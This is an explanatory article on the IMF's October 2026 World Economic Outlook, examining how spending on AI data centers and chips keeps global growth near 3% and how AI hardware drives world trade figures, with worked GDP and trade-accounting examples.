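# The IMF's October 2026 Outlook: How AI Investment Keeps Global Growth Near 3%

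## What did the IMF report in Bangkok in October 2026?

On 13 October 2026, staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published a forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025. War in the Middle East had cut oil and gas shipments and pushed up energy prices, and such shocks have often come before recessions. The day before, at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok, IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva credited heavy investment in artificial intelligence (AI) with keeping growth near 3%. AI investment is spending on data centers, the chips and servers inside them, and power and cooling equipment. News reports often combined her remark with the staff forecast, although the two are different claims.

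### The IMF and the *World Economic Outlook*

The IMF has about 190 member countries. Forty-four governments agreed in 1944 to set it up, along with the World Bank, which finances development. The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency and monitors all its members' economies. The *World Economic Outlook* (WEO), the best-known product of that monitoring, comes out in full each April and October. An official said at the IMF's *Press Conference on the Release of the January 2026 World Economic Outlook* (2026) that the updates in between are shorter and cover fewer countries. Finance ministries, central banks and investors use the WEO as a common starting point for their own budgets and forecasts.

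IMF staff wrote the October edition of the *World Economic Outlook* (2026), subtitled *Resilience Under Strain, Urgent Choices*. According to a disclaimer at the front, its views are not necessarily those of the Executive Directors, who represent the member countries. The directors discussed the report on 28 September, so the forecast was already about two weeks old when it came out.

The central forecast in the WEO is a baseline. A baseline of 3.1% growth means that IMF staff expect 3.1% growth if a list of stated assumptions holds. Some of these assumptions are conventions that hardly anyone believes literally. In the October edition, staff assumed that most real effective exchange rates (a currency's value against those of its trading partners, adjusted for prices) would stay at their average for 31 July to 28 August 2026, and that governments would stick to their established policies.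 Other assumptions are judgments about events, and in 2026 the important ones concerned the war.

Those judgments had already been wrong twice that year. In April, IMF staff were unsure enough to publish a "reference forecast" in the *World Economic Outlook* instead of a "baseline". It assumed, wrongly, that the war's disruptions would fade by the middle of 2026. In July, according to The Nightly's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3 per cent*, the forecasts assumed that the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, would reopen later that month and return to normal by March 2027. US strikes on Iran had already resumed when the IMF published that forecast, and the strait did not reopen on schedule. By October, the IMF assumed that it would reopen in March 2027.

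The growth forecast still has value, but a baseline forecast can be wrong because a ceasefire failed, even when the economics behind it was sound. It can also be nearly right by luck, if one bad assumption cancels out another.

### How the IMF calculates world growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. It can rise because the country produces more or because prices go up. Real GDP growth counts only the change in production. Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves at $2 one year and 102 loaves at $2.10 the next. Its sales rise from $200 to $214.20, or about 7%, but its real output rises by only 2%. Nordqvist (2026) pointed out in *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock* that the IMF's headline figures measure real growth.

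To get from countries to the world, the IMF takes a weighted average of national growth rates:

world growth = (weight of A × growth of A) + (weight of B × growth of B) + …

A country's weight is its share of world output, which depends on how one values that output. Market exchange rates understate production in poorer countries, where many things cost less. If a haircut costs the equivalent of $20 in one country and $10 in another, the second haircut counts as half as much output at market rates. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by valuing the same haircut at the same price everywhere. The IMF's headline world figure uses PPP weights.

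Two invented countries show how much the choice matters. Country B has lower prices, so its output doubles when PPP replaces market exchange rates.

| | Country A | Country B | World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output at market exchange rates | $1,000 billion | $500 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Output at PPP | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $2,000 billion |
| Real growth | 2% | 5% | |
| World growth, market weights (⅔ and ⅓) | | | 3.0% |
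| World growth, PPP weights (½ and ½) | | | 3.5% |

Neither economy changes between the last two rows, but world growth is half a point higher with PPP weights. If an AI boom adds 0.6 percentage points to growth in country A and nothing in country B, world growth rises by 0.4 points with market weights and 0.3 points with PPP weights. A boom concentrated in rich countries therefore looks smaller in the IMF's headline number than it would at market exchange rates.

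The October figures follow the same pattern. The IMF forecast 2026 growth of 2.1% in advanced economies, Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. The forecast for emerging and developing economies was 3.7%, according to 后 (2026) in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that translates long passages of the WEO. Advanced economies produce roughly 40% of world output at PPP, and weights of 40% and 60% give 3.06%, which rounds to the published 3.1%. At market exchange rates the shares are roughly reversed, and the same two growth rates would give about 2.7%. The 2.7% is a rough calculation, not an IMF forecast (the WEO has a separate overview with market weights), but it shows that "around 3%" depends partly on the weights.

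### The headline forecast and its assumptions

The IMF's baseline forecast is for the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, 0.1 points more than it forecast in July, and by 3.4% in 2027. Both rates are below the pre-pandemic average, which Nation Thailand's *World economy is doing "better than feared, but worse than needed"* (2025) gave as 3.7%. IMF staff still made resilience their main message. *Resilient?* (Roberts, 2026) quotes a passage in which they list the pandemic, two wars and new trade barriers, and conclude that "despite this barrage of shocks, the global economy has held up".

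Three assumptions matter most to the numbers.

IMF staff assumed that oil would average $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 41% above the 2025 average, which implies that oil cost around $68 a barrel before the shock. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reported for Reuters that the long conflict had kept oil above $100. The price would have to fall by about an eighth from $100 to reach the 2027 average, so the baseline already includes a fair amount of price relief.

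About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). IMF staff assumed that the strait would reopen in March 2027 and that conditions would broadly return to prewar levels by October 2027.

Kurtenbach reported that the forecasts also assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate. IMF staff treated a sharp fall in AI investment as a risk to the forecast and left it out of the baseline.

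The forecast rise in world growth from 3.1% to 3.4% in 2027 depends mainly on the strait reopening, not on a faster AI boom. Growth in emerging and developing economies rises from 3.7% to 4.4% that year, and the IMF reported that the regions hit directly by the conflict drive this V-shaped path. With PPP weights, the recovery in emerging economies adds about 0.4 points to world growth, more than the whole forecast rise, while growth in advanced economies slows. If the strait stays shut past March, the IMF would probably have to cut the 3.4% forecast first.

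The oil and AI assumptions are also linked. Data centers use a lot of electricity, and IMF staff warned that energy constraints could weaken the momentum from AI. A longer closure could therefore reduce growth both by raising fuel prices and by slowing data center construction.

### What Georgieva said on 12 October

Georgieva spoke the day before the WEO came out. According to Reuters' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026), she called the AI boom "a demand shock, an investment shock". A demand shock is a sudden change in how much people and firms want to buy. She contrasted it with the energy supply shock, a sudden change in how much energy producers can deliver and at what cost. She argued that the boom had shifted the world economy into a higher gear, and that this "is what is keeping the world economy growing at around 3%" while the energy shock slowed growth.

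That causal claim implies that without the AI boom, growth in 2026 would have fallen noticeably below 3%. She did not specify how far below in the remarks that Reuters reported. The figures in those remarks were for Asia, where the boom could add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to growth in advanced economies and 0.2 to 0.8 points in emerging ones. Those ranges alone are not enough to calculate a global figure because they leave out the United States, Europe and everywhere else.

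Georgieva's sentence could be true even if AI investment supplied less than half of the world's growth. Most growth in a normal year comes from ordinary increases in what people make and buy. If other forces would have left global growth at 2.7%, 0.3 points from AI would be enough to keep it "around 3%". She was talking about buying equipment and constructing buildings, which raise demand whether or not the finished data centers ever earn back their cost. She did not claim here that AI was making workers or firms more productive.

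### What the WEO added on 13 October

Silvana Tenreyro, the IMF's chief economist and director of research, presented the WEO to reporters the next day and called the outlook "highly uneven". Georgieva had talked about total world growth, while Tenreyro and her staff focused more on how it was spread among countries. The first chapter opens under the heading "A Split View of the Global Economy" and attributes this "split global economy" to the combined effects of geopolitics and technology. Countries that sell energy or AI hardware are partly protected, while many others face more expensive imports and weaker demand.

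According to the WEO, "growth is being reallocated across countries" based on their exposure to the war and to AI demand. As evidence, IMF staff noted that 32 countries now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in the April forecast. This supports the claim that growth has become more concentrated, but it doesn't show how much AI adds to the total, because global growth of 3.1% could be this concentrated whether AI contributed a lot or a little.

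The WEO's view of AI is close to Georgieva's but more guarded. IMF staff also called the technology boom a positive demand shock, but they left open whether it would later become a positive supply shock, meaning that AI would let economies produce more from the same resources. They also listed other reasons growth had held up, none of which appear in Georgieva's sentence: rerouted shipping, oil from storage, flexible supply, government support for households and firms, and economies that need less energy per unit of output than in past decades. According to ThaiPublica's Thai-language report on the briefing (2026), Tenreyro attributed a substantial part of the resilience to adjustments in energy markets and warned that some of them were nearing their limits.

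### How the two statements became one

Lawder's report on 13 October began with the IMF forecasting growth above 3% "as strong AI investment offsets the energy shock". The figure comes from the WEO, and the explanation is close to what Georgieva had said the day before. This is a fair summary of the IMF's general view. Neither the 3.1% forecast nor Georgieva's sentence includes a measurement of AI's share of that growth, though a reader could easily conclude from the report that the forecast did.

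Lawder also reported, more narrowly, that continued AI investment was largely responsible for the forecast's slight improvement since July, a tenth of a point for 2026. Evidence that AI investment explains such a small increase does little to show that it is keeping growth at 3% rather than well below. Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) instead attributed the upgrade to the "resilience" of advanced economies in the face of high energy prices, which describes the outcome but doesn't identify its cause.

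Georgieva returned to the subject on 16 October in her annual address to the IMF's Board of Governors, with wording closer to the WEO's. According to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026), she described "two big opposing forces", energy supply shocks and AI-led investment, and said the forecast for 2026 was 3.1%, the same as a year earlier. The forecast would be unchanged if the two forces were about equal, but also if both were small, or if the other cushions that IMF staff listed had absorbed most of the energy shock before AI investment had any effect.

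## How does spending on data centers and chips become economic growth?

AI investment can offset an energy shock only to the extent that it adds to GDP. A dollar spent on a data center doesn't always add a dollar to the host country's GDP. The amount it adds depends on what the builder buys and where it is made.

### What the money buys

An AI data center is a large building full of servers, which are computers stacked in racks. The expensive parts of a server are its processors, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, and the memory chips that feed them data. Networking equipment, mostly switches and optical cables, links thousands of processors so they can work on one task. Transformers, backup generators and a grid connection supply power, and fans or liquid cooling remove heat. The servers often cost more than the building and everything else in it.

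Some of the spending happens outside the data center. A summary of the October WEO in the Chinese financial newspaper 中国证券报, *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), lists power generation and grid connections alongside chips, cloud infrastructure and cooling. *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centers will use 3% of the world's electricity by 2030, more than Japan uses today. When a utility builds a power plant to meet that demand, the cost appears in the utility's accounts, not a technology company's.

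Four American companies do much of the building. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) gave their plans for capital spending, meaning purchases of long-lasting assets such as buildings and equipment:

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
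| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| Total | up to about $740 billion |

The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%* (2026), so the planned increase is as much as $330 billion, or 80%. Companies have raised their plans during the year, and some sources still cite older totals. *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%* (Stan, 2026) still gave $660 billion to $690 billion for major tech companies on 12 October. All these totals are rough measures of AI investment. Amazon's includes warehouses for its shops, for example, and all of them leave out other American builders and all of China. The United States and China together account for 57% of new data centers since 2024, according to 中国证券报's summary.

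In September 2026, Chinese media reported a much larger number, saying that the IMF expected AI investment to exceed $2 trillion that year. The figure appears in the annual report that the Fund published on 23 September, but 21世纪经济报道's *IMF称AI投资今年或超2万亿美元* (2026) noted that the report was citing outside estimates. 界面新闻's *IMF：2026年全球AI投资规模或突破2万亿美元 成为增长重要驱动力* (2026) left that out and attributed the figure to the IMF. The total covers AI investment worldwide, led by the private sector, and neither article breaks it down into categories such as buildings, chips and software. The four companies' plans come to little more than a third of it. Either other firms are spending a great deal, or the total includes more than data centers and their equipment.

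Estimates of AI investment vary greatly with what they count and when they were made. In a bulletin, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, put global AI-related investment at $500 billion, a quarter of the figure in the IMF's annual report. The bank's estimate is evidently older, since four companies alone now plan to spend more. The bulletin also gives a narrower figure that is easier to interpret. US spending on data centers, the equipment inside them and factories for IT hardware had reached 0.8% of US GDP.

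### What counts as investment in GDP

Economists divide GDP by who buys the output:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is consumption, the goods and services that households buy. I is investment, mainly in new buildings, equipment and software. G is government spending on goods and services. X is exports and M is imports. Xinhua reported that consumption, fiscal policy and technology investment were supporting the IMF's 2.3% growth forecast for the United States. These correspond roughly to C, G and I, although tax cuts, which are part of fiscal policy, work mostly through C.

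In GDP statistics, investment has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. If a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, GDP doesn't change, because the purchase only transfers money and ownership. If the developer then spends the money on renting servers from the same cloud company, statisticians normally treat the rent as a business expense, not a final purchase. Georgieva described circular deals of this kind between the big cloud companies and AI developers. The announced values of these deals add up to far more than the deals add to GDP. The cloud company's purchases of new servers do count as investment, but land doesn't, because nobody produced it this year.

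### Following $100 around the world

Suppose, using invented amounts, that an American company spends $100 on a data center, not counting the land. It pays $40 to American builders, electricians and equipment makers, and $60 for servers from Taiwan. To make the servers, the Taiwanese manufacturer buys $25 of memory chips from South Korea, and the Korean chipmaker buys $5 of chemicals from Japan.

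| Economy | Investment | Exports | Imports | Added to GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $100 | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Taiwan | $0 | $60 | $25 | $35 |
| South Korea | $0 | $25 | $5 | $20 |
| Japan | $0 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| World | $100 | $90 | $90 | $100 |

A $100 data center raises US investment by the full $100 but US GDP by only $40, because firms abroad produced the other 60%, which is the data center's import content. Not all of that $60 stays in Taiwan, because Taiwan's exports have import content of their own. The October WEO charts how much of the value of Korean and Taiwanese technology exports reaches other economies, under the term "value-added spillovers."

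Imports cancel out in the world total because each one is also another country's export. The US import of $60 is Taiwan's export of $60, and the same is true of the chips and the chemicals. Exports and imports both sum to $90, so world GDP rises by exactly what the American company spent. The IMF's claim is about world growth, which import content doesn't weaken, even though it can make AI investment look weak in US statistics.

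Imports don't reduce GDP, though the minus sign in front of M leads many people to think they do. The $60 of servers is already counted in the $100 of investment, so subtracting it only takes out what Americans didn't produce. If the company had canceled the servers and built an empty hall for $40, US GDP would still have risen by $40.

Many AI processors are made in Asia from American designs, so some of the money spent on them returns to the United States. If the Taiwanese manufacturer paid $10 of its $60 to an American firm for a design, the payment would count as a US export. US GDP would then rise by $50, and Taiwan's would rise by $25 instead of $35. The world total would still be $100. Companies may book profits from designs in a third country for tax reasons, which makes national figures for the AI boom less certain.

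If the four companies spent their whole planned increase of $330 billion in the United States, and imports made up 60% of it, about $130 billion would go to US GDP and about $200 billion to other economies. This is why investment by a few American firms can raise growth in Asia. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) said that AI-driven demand was helping countries integrated into the global technology value chain.

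### Why spending has to keep rising

Spending adds to GDP growth only when it rises from one year to the next. Suppose a country with no imports spends $100 billion on data centers in year one, $150 billion in year two, $150 billion in year three and $120 billion in year four. Data centers add $50 billion to the change in GDP in year two, add nothing in year three and subtract $30 billion in year four, even though spending is still higher than in year one. The BIS bulletin's figure of 0.8% of US GDP is a level of spending, not a 0.8-point contribution to growth.

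Paying more for the same equipment doesn't add to real growth either. A server that costs 20% more than an identical one did last year counts as the same amount of real investment.

AI hardware also ages quickly. An article in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2026) compared AI to electricity, which also needs continuous investment in grids, hardware and complementary assets. It cited an estimate that data centers may need $6.7 trillion of capital spending by 2030. Part of that money will replace worn-out or outdated servers. Replacements count fully in GDP, which doesn't subtract wear and tear. A country could therefore report high AI investment for years while its stock of computing equipment grew much more slowly.

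### Wages, orders and share prices

The $100 can lead to further spending. An electrician who earns more from data center work may eat out more often, which gives the restaurant's staff more to spend. Suppose each person in the chain spends a quarter of any extra income on American goods and services, while the rest goes to taxes, savings and imports. The original $40 leads to $10 of extra consumption, then $2.50, then about $0.60, and US GDP rises by roughly $53 in all. Similar rounds of spending follow in Taiwan and South Korea.

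Suppliers' orders are easy to count twice. The Korean chipmaker's $25 sale is already included in the price of the servers, so it isn't added to the $100. But if a run of orders leads the chipmaker to build a factory, that factory is new investment and does add to GDP.

Rising share prices add to growth through consumption, because people who feel richer tend to spend more. Economists call this the wealth effect. The rise itself isn't part of GDP, since nobody has produced anything when a $100 share becomes a $120 share. The wealth effect could be sizable in the United States because the stock market is so large relative to the economy. According to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (January 2026), the market value of US companies had risen to 226% of US output, from 132% in 2001.

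With the stock market at 226% of GDP, a 10% rise in share prices creates paper wealth worth about 23% of a year's output. Assuming shareholders spend 3 cents of each extra dollar, consumption rises by roughly 0.7% of GDP. Changing that assumption changes the result proportionally. The true effect is probably smaller because foreigners own some of the shares, some of the extra spending goes on imports, and wealthy households, who own most shares, tend to spend little of each additional dollar. Even so, the wealth effect could be of the same order of magnitude as the direct effect of building data centers, although only part of any rise in share prices is due to AI.

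The wealth effect can also work in reverse. Deniz Igan, who heads world economic studies in the IMF's research department, told Yicai that if investors came to expect smaller productivity gains from AI, falling share prices would have a negative wealth effect. Data center construction and consumption could then weaken together, because both depend partly on expected profits.

### A demand shock now and perhaps a supply shock later

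IMF officials call the boom a demand shock because all its effects so far come from spending. Igan said the boom currently appears mainly as higher investment and exports, and raises inflation pressure along with economic activity.

The inflation pressure points to a limit on the arithmetic above. GDP rises by the full $40 in the United States only if the builders and materials would otherwise have been idle. If every electrician already has work, the data center company has to outbid other employers, and a hospital or housing project may be delayed. GDP would still include $40 of data center construction, but less of other output. According to 中国证券报, IMF staff noted that AI spending had already raised demand for construction services, land, energy and skilled labor before AI had made the wider economy more productive. An estimate that adds up AI investment but ignores the projects it displaces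 will overstate how much growth would be lost without AI.

A supply shock would come from using the data centers, for example if AI tools let a law firm handle 110 cases with the staff who used to handle 100. Output could then rise without pushing up prices. Georgieva called this the real promise of AI and estimated that it might raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year for a decade, which would leave world output about 5% higher than otherwise. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) similarly says that AI is likely to boost growth mainly through investment in the near term, while faster productivity growth would be its most important contribution in the medium term. Estimates of that productivity effect range from modest to transformative.

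The supply gain from data centers depends on firms reorganizing work around the technology and employees learning to use it, and Georgieva cautioned that such transformations "rarely happen overnight". The demand effect fades as soon as spending stops rising. If construction levels off before businesses have learned to use the new computing capacity, AI investment could stop supporting growth some years before productivity gains from AI begin to, and many of the servers bought in 2026 might need replacing by then.

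## How much of the rise in world trade comes from AI hardware?

AI hardware, meaning the chips, servers and related computing equipment traded for AI data centers, accounted for 47% of the growth in world goods trade in the first half of 2026, according to the World Trade Organization (WTO). That share is based on dollar values, which rise with prices as well as quantities. IMF staff found that higher prices had pushed up AI trade more than larger quantities had. Real GDP counts only quantities, so the 47% could overstate how much AI trade adds to world growth.

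### What the WEO reported about AI trade

The Indian news agency IANS quoted the main trade findings from the IMF's October WEO in *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). Net trade in AI hardware had grown "exponentially" relative to world GDP, which IMF staff attributed to "price effects rather than volumes". Taiwan and South Korea supplied 62% of net trade in AI computing hardware, and the United States and China accounted for more than 75% of net imports in 2025. The evidence is in the WEO's discussion of the sources of resilience, with a chart titled "AI Trade: Boom, Concentration, and Magnitude".

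A country's net trade in AI hardware is its exports of that hardware minus its imports. Customs officers record a product's full value each time it crosses a border, so gross trade figures count the same chip repeatedly. In the $100 data center example above, a Korean firm sold $25 of memory chips to a Taiwanese manufacturer, which built them into $60 of servers for an American buyer.

| | Exports of AI hardware | Imports of AI hardware | Net trade |
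| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | $25 | $0 | +$25 |
| Taiwan | $60 | $25 | +$35 |
| United States | $0 | $60 | −$60 |
| Total | $85 | $85 | $0 |

Gross exports are $85, but the American buyer received only $60 of hardware. The Korean and Taiwanese surpluses add up to that $60. If the manufacturer sent the finished servers through Malaysia for testing, gross exports would rise to $145. Net trade would stay at about $60, because Malaysia's imports and exports would nearly cancel out.

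Trade balances sum to zero across all countries, so "62% of net trade" presumably means 62% of the combined surpluses of the countries that sell more AI hardware than they buy.

Net trade also differs from the value each country adds, which the WEO's work on value-added spillovers is meant to measure. A country that exports $50 billion of ordinary servers and imports $50 billion of advanced processors has net trade of zero, though its factories depend on both. Korea's $25 in the table still includes $5 of Japanese chemicals.

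### The WTO and UNCTAD estimates

The WTO published its own outlook on 8 October, five days before the WEO. The value of trade in what it calls AI-enabling goods was 67% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier (Keaten, *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%*, Associated Press, 2026). It had grown by 16% in 2024 and 31% in 2025. Total goods trade grew by 15% in value but only 3.5% in volume, one of the widest gaps in recent years, according to Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026).

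The WTO's figures are consistent with each other. A product's contribution to trade growth is its initial share of trade multiplied by its own growth rate. AI goods grew 67% and supplied 47% of a 15% rise in goods trade, or about 7 percentage points. They must therefore have made up about 10.5% of goods trade a year earlier, and would now make up about 15%. Robert Staiger, the WTO's chief economist, put their current share at just under 15% in an interview with 冯 (2026) for Yicai, *押宝AI爆发式增长，WTO首席经济学家解析关税为何对全球贸易冲击有限*.

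UNCTAD, the United Nations agency for trade and development, found almost the same contribution. 潘 (2026) reported in *全球经济复苏悄然“踩刹车”，AI撑起半壁贸易增量* that AI hardware added 6.8 percentage points to goods trade growth in the first half of 2026, compared with 0.2 points ten years earlier. This figure almost certainly measures value too, since it is nearly twice the WTO's figure for total volume growth. The two agencies probably use many of the same customs records, so their agreement is more a check on the arithmetic than independent confirmation.

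AI hardware's share of trade growth is less certain than its contribution in percentage points. UNCTAD estimated in its *Global Trade Update (July/August 2026)* (2026) that goods trade had grown by 12.5% in the first half, not 15%. AI's 6.8 points would be 54% of the lower figure and 45% of the higher one, so the evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than "about half".

Goods unrelated to AI added the other half, about 8 points, which means trade in them grew by roughly 9% in value. Much of that increase came from the energy shock, which raised the prices of oil, gas and fertilizer.

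The WTO's 47% figure is a share of growth in gross trade, not GDP growth. Gross trade counts some chips more than once and leaves out everything that people produce and use in the same country, which is most of world output.

### Why the estimates for 2025 disagree

Published growth rates for AI trade in 2025 range from 22% to 37%, mainly because there is no official category of "AI goods". A memory chip may end up in an AI server or a car, and customs forms don't record which, so statisticians have to choose a list of product codes and count everything under them.

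The WTO seems to have changed its list between March and October 2026. The table compares the WTO's three most recent estimates, all in value terms.

| WTO estimate | Period | Products mentioned | Growth in AI goods | Share of goods trade | Share of trade growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | First half of 2025 | Semiconductors, servers, telecommunications equipment and about 100 other product lines | Nearly 20% | 15% | 43% |
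| March 2026 | All of 2025 | Electronic components, servers, data center equipment, telecommunications hardware | 21.9% | Nearly 17% | 42% |
| October 2026 | First half of 2026 | Semiconductors, electronic components, servers, chipmaking lithography machines | 67% | Just under 15% | 47% |

The figures in the first row come from PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth* and those in the second from Index1520's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics*. AI goods grew much faster than other goods but ended up with a smaller share of trade, which could not have happened if the list of AI goods had stayed the same. The 2025 growth rate also changed, from 21.9% in March to 31% in October. A shorter list, concentrated on the fastest-growing products, would explain both changes. The WTO may have dropped telecommunications equipment, which appears only in the earlier descriptions.

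Axios' *Global trade grew in 2025 despite Trump tariffs, two reports show* (2026) gives a third figure for 2025, a 37% rise in shipments of AI hardware. A shorter list of products gives faster growth but a smaller share of trade. These effects partly cancel out in the contribution to trade growth, which is why the last column of the table changes so little. Because the lists differ, the jump from 20% growth to 67% is a poor measure of how much the boom accelerated. The WTO's October figures of 31% and 67% are a better comparison, and they still show growth more than doubling.

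### Why forecasters were surprised

The WTO raised its forecast for growth in goods trade volume in 2026 from 1.9% to 3.9%. The previous autumn it had expected 0.5%. Staiger said his team had assumed that AI trade would slow after a strong 2025, partly because of "market saturation", but that this had not happened. UNCTAD economists made a similar mistake in *AI-driven trade boom masks broader slowdown*, where they projected goods trade growth of 1.5% to 2.5% for 2026, partly because they expected the AI boom to cool.

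AI may not explain the whole upgrade. In March, the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) calculated that trade would grow 0.5 percentage points faster if AI goods did as well as in 2025, and 0.5 points slower if oil prices stayed high. The 1.9% baseline included neither effect, and the two together would have left it unchanged. The October forecast is 2 points above that baseline.

AI trade did much better than the March scenario assumed, so it could explain well over 0.5 points. The WTO also credited supply chains that adapted to the war. Middle Eastern exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG) fell by 47% in the first half of the year, but world LNG exports fell by only about 1% because other suppliers shipped more. Crude oil exports fell by nearly a quarter in the region but by about 6% worldwide. These replacement shipments supported trade volumes independently of AI.

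### Who sells and who buys

Few countries can make advanced chips in large quantities. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI processors, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that goes with them. A new chip factory takes years to build, so a sudden rise in demand mostly benefits existing factories.

Other Asian countries test and package chips and assemble servers. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that in July the IMF named Malaysia and Thailand alongside Korea and Taiwan as the top AI hardware exporters, and that growth in these four economies had beaten the IMF's forecasts. Countries that do assembly import many of the parts, so they look more important in gross trade than in net trade.

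Imports of AI hardware are even more concentrated in a few countries than exports are. UNCTAD found that servers and similar machines accounted for about three quarters of the 4% growth in US goods imports in 2025. In China, rising imports of the same machines almost offset a net decline in imports of all other products.

The WTO forecasts that North American goods imports will grow by just 1.4% in 2026, although the region is the main buyer of AI hardware. Staiger told 冯 that this was because the 2025 figures were distorted. American companies had rushed to import goods in early 2025 before new tariffs took effect, so imports in the first quarter of 2026 were 10.6% lower than a year earlier. In the second quarter they were 5.3% higher.

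Customs data are a poor guide to who earns the money from AI hardware. 程 (2026) reported in *2.6%！联合国贸发会议预测，2026年全球GDP增长将放缓* that UNCTAD's annual report attributed 67% of the value created in AI to one American chip designer, Nvidia. Nvidia has its processors made in Asia, so a shipment of them to Texas counts as a US import even though much of the price becomes Nvidia's profit.

### What happens when chip prices double

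Suppose a country makes 100 chips a year without imported parts, exports them all at $10 each, and produces $9,000 of other goods and services. The price of chips then doubles, while the number of chips and all other prices stay the same.

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips exported | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Value of exports | $1,000 | $2,000 | +100% |
| GDP at current prices | $10,000 | $11,000 | +10% |
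| Real GDP | $10,000 | $10,000 | 0% |
| Real income | $10,000 | $11,000 | +10% |

Real GDP stays the same because the country produces what it did before, but its people are better off. If an imported machine costs $100, a year's chip exports used to pay for 10 machines and now pay for 20. The country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports, have doubled. Real income, in the last row, adjusts real GDP for that gain in buying power.

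The country that buys the chips pays $1,000 more for the same equipment. Its investment and imports both rise by $1,000 at current prices, so they cancel out in its GDP, but its real income falls by $1,000. For the world as a whole, the price increase moves income from buyers to sellers and creates no output. If chips were a tenth of world trade and nothing else changed, the value of trade would rise by 10%. AI hardware would account for all of that growth, even though the quantity of goods traded stayed the same.

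A chip exporter can use this gain to pay for more expensive energy. Suppose the country in the table also imports $1,000 of oil, and the price of oil rises by 41%, as the IMF assumes for 2026. The same oil then costs $410 more, which leaves $590 of the $1,000 gain from chips. AI can therefore protect a country like Korea from the energy shock even if chip factories produce nothing extra. It can't protect the whole world this way, because chip buyers have lost what chip sellers gained.

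Higher chip prices could still raise world output indirectly. A chipmaker with record profits may build another factory or pay bonuses that its workers spend. If chip buyers cover the higher price by borrowing or using spare cash, rather than by cutting other spending, total demand rises.

### How much of the AI trade boom is real?

Most of the increase in the value of world trade in 2026 is due to higher prices, including the price of oil. UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update (December 2026)* (2026) put trade in goods and services at about $41 trillion for the year, up more than $5 trillion from 2025. Sangeetha G (2026) reported in *Global Trade To Grow 18% To Touch $41 trn* that goods make up more than $31 trillion of that. The WTO put goods trade at $26.26 trillion in 2025, which implies growth of about 18% in value. Volumes are growing far more slowly, by 3.9% in the WTO's forecast and a little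 over 5% according to the World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026*.

The effect of AI hardware on trade volumes depends on how much of the 67% rise in its value came from higher prices and how much from larger quantities. The table below uses the WTO's first-half figures to compare different splits. The price increases in the first column are hypothetical. The other columns follow from them, given that AI goods started at 10.5% of trade and total trade volume grew by 3.5%.

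| If AI hardware prices rose by | Quantities rose by | AI goods added to trade volume | All other goods added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 67% | 7.0 points | −3.5 points |
| 20% | 39% | 4.1 points | −0.6 points |
| 40% | 19% | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 67% | 0% | 0 points | 3.5 points |

The top row is hard to believe because it would require trade in everything else to shrink by about 4%. Even crude oil shipments, which were at the center of the energy shock, fell by only about 6%. So prices probably did rise, as IMF staff found.

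If prices rose 40%, they would explain most of the rise in the value of AI trade, but AI goods would still account for more than half of the growth in trade *volume*. The IMF's finding on prices and the WTO's view that AI gave trade a real boost can therefore both be right. They would conflict only if nearly all of the 67% rise came from prices.

Measuring the price of a chip is also difficult, because chips keep improving. Suppose a new processor costs twice as much as the old one and does four times as many calculations. A statistician who counts processors will record that the price doubled, even though the price of computing power halved and its quantity quadrupled. If the price data behind the IMF's finding miss some of the improvement in AI processors, they overstate the role of prices and understate real growth. The problem is smaller for standard memory chips, because a higher price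 for the same model is a real price increase.

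## How did the IMF measure AI's contribution to growth?

IMF officials have given several estimates of how much using AI could add to countries' growth over many years. Georgieva's claim about 3% growth depends instead on how much AI investment added to world growth in 2026. She didn't give that figure, and press coverage of the WEO doesn't include it. The basic arithmetic is easy, but the result depends heavily on how one treats imports and what the builders and chipmakers would have done otherwise.

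### Where Georgieva's ranges come from

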